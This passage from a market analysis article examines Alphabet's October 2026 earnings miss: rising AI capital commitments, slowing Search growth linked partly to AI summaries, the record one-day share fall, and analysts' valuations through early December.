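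The $300 billion is more likely an analysts' forecast. In July the consensus for 2027 had been $265 billion, and Guggenheim expected nearly $350 billion. The $300 billion would be about $120 billion more than Alphabet's operating cash flow over the twelve months to September.

Alphabet's contracts also point to higher spending. Rijo found that purchase commitments rose from $811 billion at the end of June to $924 billion at the end of September, and leases that had not yet started rose from $85 billion to $131 billion. The most Alphabet could owe under its backstops and guarantees for other companies nearly doubled, to $98.5 billion.

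Google Cloud's backlog grew by $54 billion to $568 billion, more slowly than the commitments. The backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. That is only 3% of the total, but it is another case where Alphabet owns part of a company that has promised to pay it.

### Why did Search slow down?

Revenue from Search and related services grew 12% to $63.4 billion, below the 15% growth analysts had expected. It had grown 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. YouTube's advertising growth also slowed, from 13% to 9%.

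The filing shows that growth slowed because the number of paid clicks was rising less quickly. Paid clicks on Google's own sites and apps rose 8% and the average price per click rose 4%, which together give the 12%. Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price rose by the same 4%, so clicks must have grown by about 12–13% in the first half of the year.

Yet Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. The extra searches evidently brought in relatively few paid clicks. One reason is AI Mode. Alphabet told analysts that questions there are on average three times as long as ordinary searches but earn less for now. Another is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of ordinary results. Bank of America's analysts wrote that Google had indicated that these slowed growth slightly. They thought the effect was probably larger outside the United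 States, where Google had only begun to put advertisements in the summaries.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, also cited a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that users who saw an AI summary clicked an ordinary search result on about 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The study did not measure clicks on advertisements, so it can't show that the summaries reduce Google's revenue, but it helps explain the worry.

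Currency movements and comparison with a stronger quarter a year earlier explain much of the slowdown. Bank of America estimated that growth had slowed by three percentage points rather than five once currency movements were excluded. Two of those three points came from the year-earlier comparison, which leaves about one point for AI summaries, competition and everything else.

But analysts already knew about the stronger comparison when they forecast 15%, and they could see most of the currency movements as they happened. Both factors better explain why growth slowed from the second quarter than why it missed forecasts. Revenue was about $1.7 billion lower than expected.

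Investors' larger fear was that the slowdown would continue. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas told clients that the results had probably revived concern about ChatGPT and Meta's Muse agent taking users from Google. If AI agents browse and shop for people, fewer people will see ads. Google replied that it had only started to earn money from its new kinds of search. Schindler, its chief business officer, said it was showing ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode on more searches, and extending them worldwide for the first time.

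### The worst day since 2004

The class A shares closed at $283.82 on 29 October, down 12.6%. It was their worst day since Google's stock market listing in 2004, exceeding the 11.6% fall in March 2020 at the start of the pandemic. Lichtenberg put the loss of market value at about $482 billion, while EconoTimes gave more than $500 billion. The higher figure fits better, because each of Alphabet's roughly 12.3 billion shares lost about $41.

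Hardly any of the fall came from the wider market. The S&P 500 lost 0.3%, and AP noted that the index would have risen without Alphabet, because four out of five of its companies gained. With the same beta of 1.2 as for July, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −12.2%, more than twice the −5.7% on 23 July.

Most analysts blamed Search. Jeffrey Wlodarczak of Pivotal Research expected pessimists to call this the first quarter in which AI had seriously hurt the search business. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors praised Google Cloud but wrote that "the problem is everything else". Dan Ives, a technology analyst who is usually optimistic about the industry, thought the cloud results mattered more than the weaker Search figure.

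Others put more weight on the cost of AI. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, wrote that Alphabet was now paying for its expansion with shareholders' money instead of its own cash, and called this "a 'how do we pay for it' problem". He also thought investors were overreacting to an $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's stakes in other companies, which Alphabet attributed to SpaceX.

Search was the newer of the two problems. Alphabet had sold shares in June, had not changed its capex guidance since July, and only repeated its warning about 2027. In July, the shares seem to have risen a little before investors heard the clear surprise about spending. In October, the shares were down more than 10% within a couple of hours of the close, without a comparable surprise about capex.

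The profit figures give more support to Lango's view. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, compared with a consensus forecast of about $3.01. The paper loss accounts for $0.55 of the gap, and the two European fines account for about $0.08 if Alphabet charged them in that quarter. That leaves about $0.26 unexplained, or 9% of the forecast.

Even if all the missing Search revenue had been profit, it would have added only about $0.11 a share after tax. Google Cloud's revenue was higher than expected, so the rest of the profit shortfall probably came mostly from costs. AI costs may therefore have reduced the quarter's profit more than weak Search revenue did, even though Search was the bigger surprise.

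The two explanations are also linked, because advertising profit helps to pay for the data centres. Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion argued that negative free cash flow becomes harder to justify if the core business isn't growing enough to compensate. If Search grew by 12% a year for three years instead of 15%, its annual revenue would end up about $29 billion lower. That would reduce annual operating profit by about $12 billion at Google Services' second-quarter margin, and Alphabet would have to replace it with cloud profit or more money from investors.

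Slower growth in Search matters more because Alphabet can't easily cut its spending in response. It has already promised to buy much of the equipment, so if advertising weakened, the cash coming in would fall long before Alphabet could spend less. An investor who had been comfortable with the spending in September could reasonably have become less so after the Search figures, even with the same opinion of the data centres.

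### How Bank of America valued Search

In July, Justin Post of Bank of America calculated that Alphabet's shares traded at about 22 times expected 2027 earnings, roughly their historical average. After the October results, at an after-hours price of about $291, they traded at about 19 times.

Post lowered his price target from $430 to $380 and cut the earnings multiple he used to value the shares from 27 to 24, because of slower growth in "high-margin" search revenue. Dividing each target by its multiple gives expected earnings of about $15.90 a share before and $15.80 after. Post seems to have barely changed his estimate of Alphabet's 2027 profit, and nearly all of the cut in his target reflects less confidence in what would happen after that.

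Within the 19 times, Bank of America valued Search at about 10 times earnings. The S&P 500 averaged 18.7, and even energy companies, the cheapest sector, were at 13. If profit is treated as cash and discounted at the 8% rate from the earlier present-value estimates, a multiple of 10 is the right price for a business whose profit will shrink by 2% a year forever, but Search revenue had just grown by 12%.

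But nobody can buy Search separately, so that multiple depends on what an analyst thinks the rest of Alphabet is worth. For example, suppose a company's shares cost $190 and it earns $10 a share, $3 from cloud and $7 from search. The whole company trades at 19 times earnings. If an analyst values the cloud business at $120 a share, $70 is left for search, or 10 times its earnings. If the analyst values cloud at $85, $105 is left for search, or 15 times its earnings.

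Bank of America's calculation assigned a high value to Google Cloud, and the bank expected $75 billion of TPU sales to outside customers in 2027. A multiple of 10 could mean that investors were far too gloomy about Search, but the share price would be the same if they instead valued the cloud business less than the bank did, perhaps because they doubted that the spending behind it would earn enough.

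### Were the people who sold in July right?

Someone who sold Alphabet at the close on 23 July avoided a further 11% loss by 29 October. But they could have sold for 10% more in mid-September, so whether selling in July looks like a good decision depends on the date used for comparison. A fall in October also can't prove that the fall in July was justified, especially when the two had different triggers. Search had just grown by 17% in July, and few of the explanations for that month's fall mentioned Search.

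Investors who sold in July because they expected demand for Google Cloud to weaken, or its margin to fall straight away, were wrong about the next quarter. Those who expected the build-out to use up more cash and reduce the company's overall margin were right. The October results did not show whether the machines would earn enough over their lifetimes, because many were not yet running.

In September the shares returned to their price before investors heard about the extra $15 billion, even though Alphabet had not reduced its plans. Investors' objection to the spending was therefore not fixed. It may have faded because Amazon and Microsoft reported good results, and returned when Search gave investors a new reason to question where the money would come from. If so, the July worry about Alphabet's margin for error was sensible, but investors could also have misjudged the risk in July, and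 what followed could have been due to chance.

The October results combined bad news about Search with bad news about free cash flow. A better test of the worry about spending would be a quarter in which Search met expectations and free cash flow was still minus $9 billion. If the shares fell heavily after such a quarter, spending would be the obvious cause.

### November and early December

The shares kept falling in November, to a low of $238.05, according to *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026), a German market report. That was 30% below the price before the July results and 16% below the close on 29 October. By 1 December they had recovered by about 15%, to roughly $274, still a fifth below their price on 22 July.

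Nearly half of that recovery came on 30 November, when the shares rose about 7%. Another German report, *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* ("Google catches up in the AI race", 2026), attributed the gain to Google's progress against its rivals. But *Wall Street Schluss* (2026) reported that technology shares in general also rose that day, so Google's progress probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

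In early December, the guidance for 2026 was still $195–205 billion, and Alphabet had given no figure for 2027. It published its first plan for 2026 with its fourth-quarter results in February, so investors will probably have to wait until February 2027 to learn how much "significantly" is.
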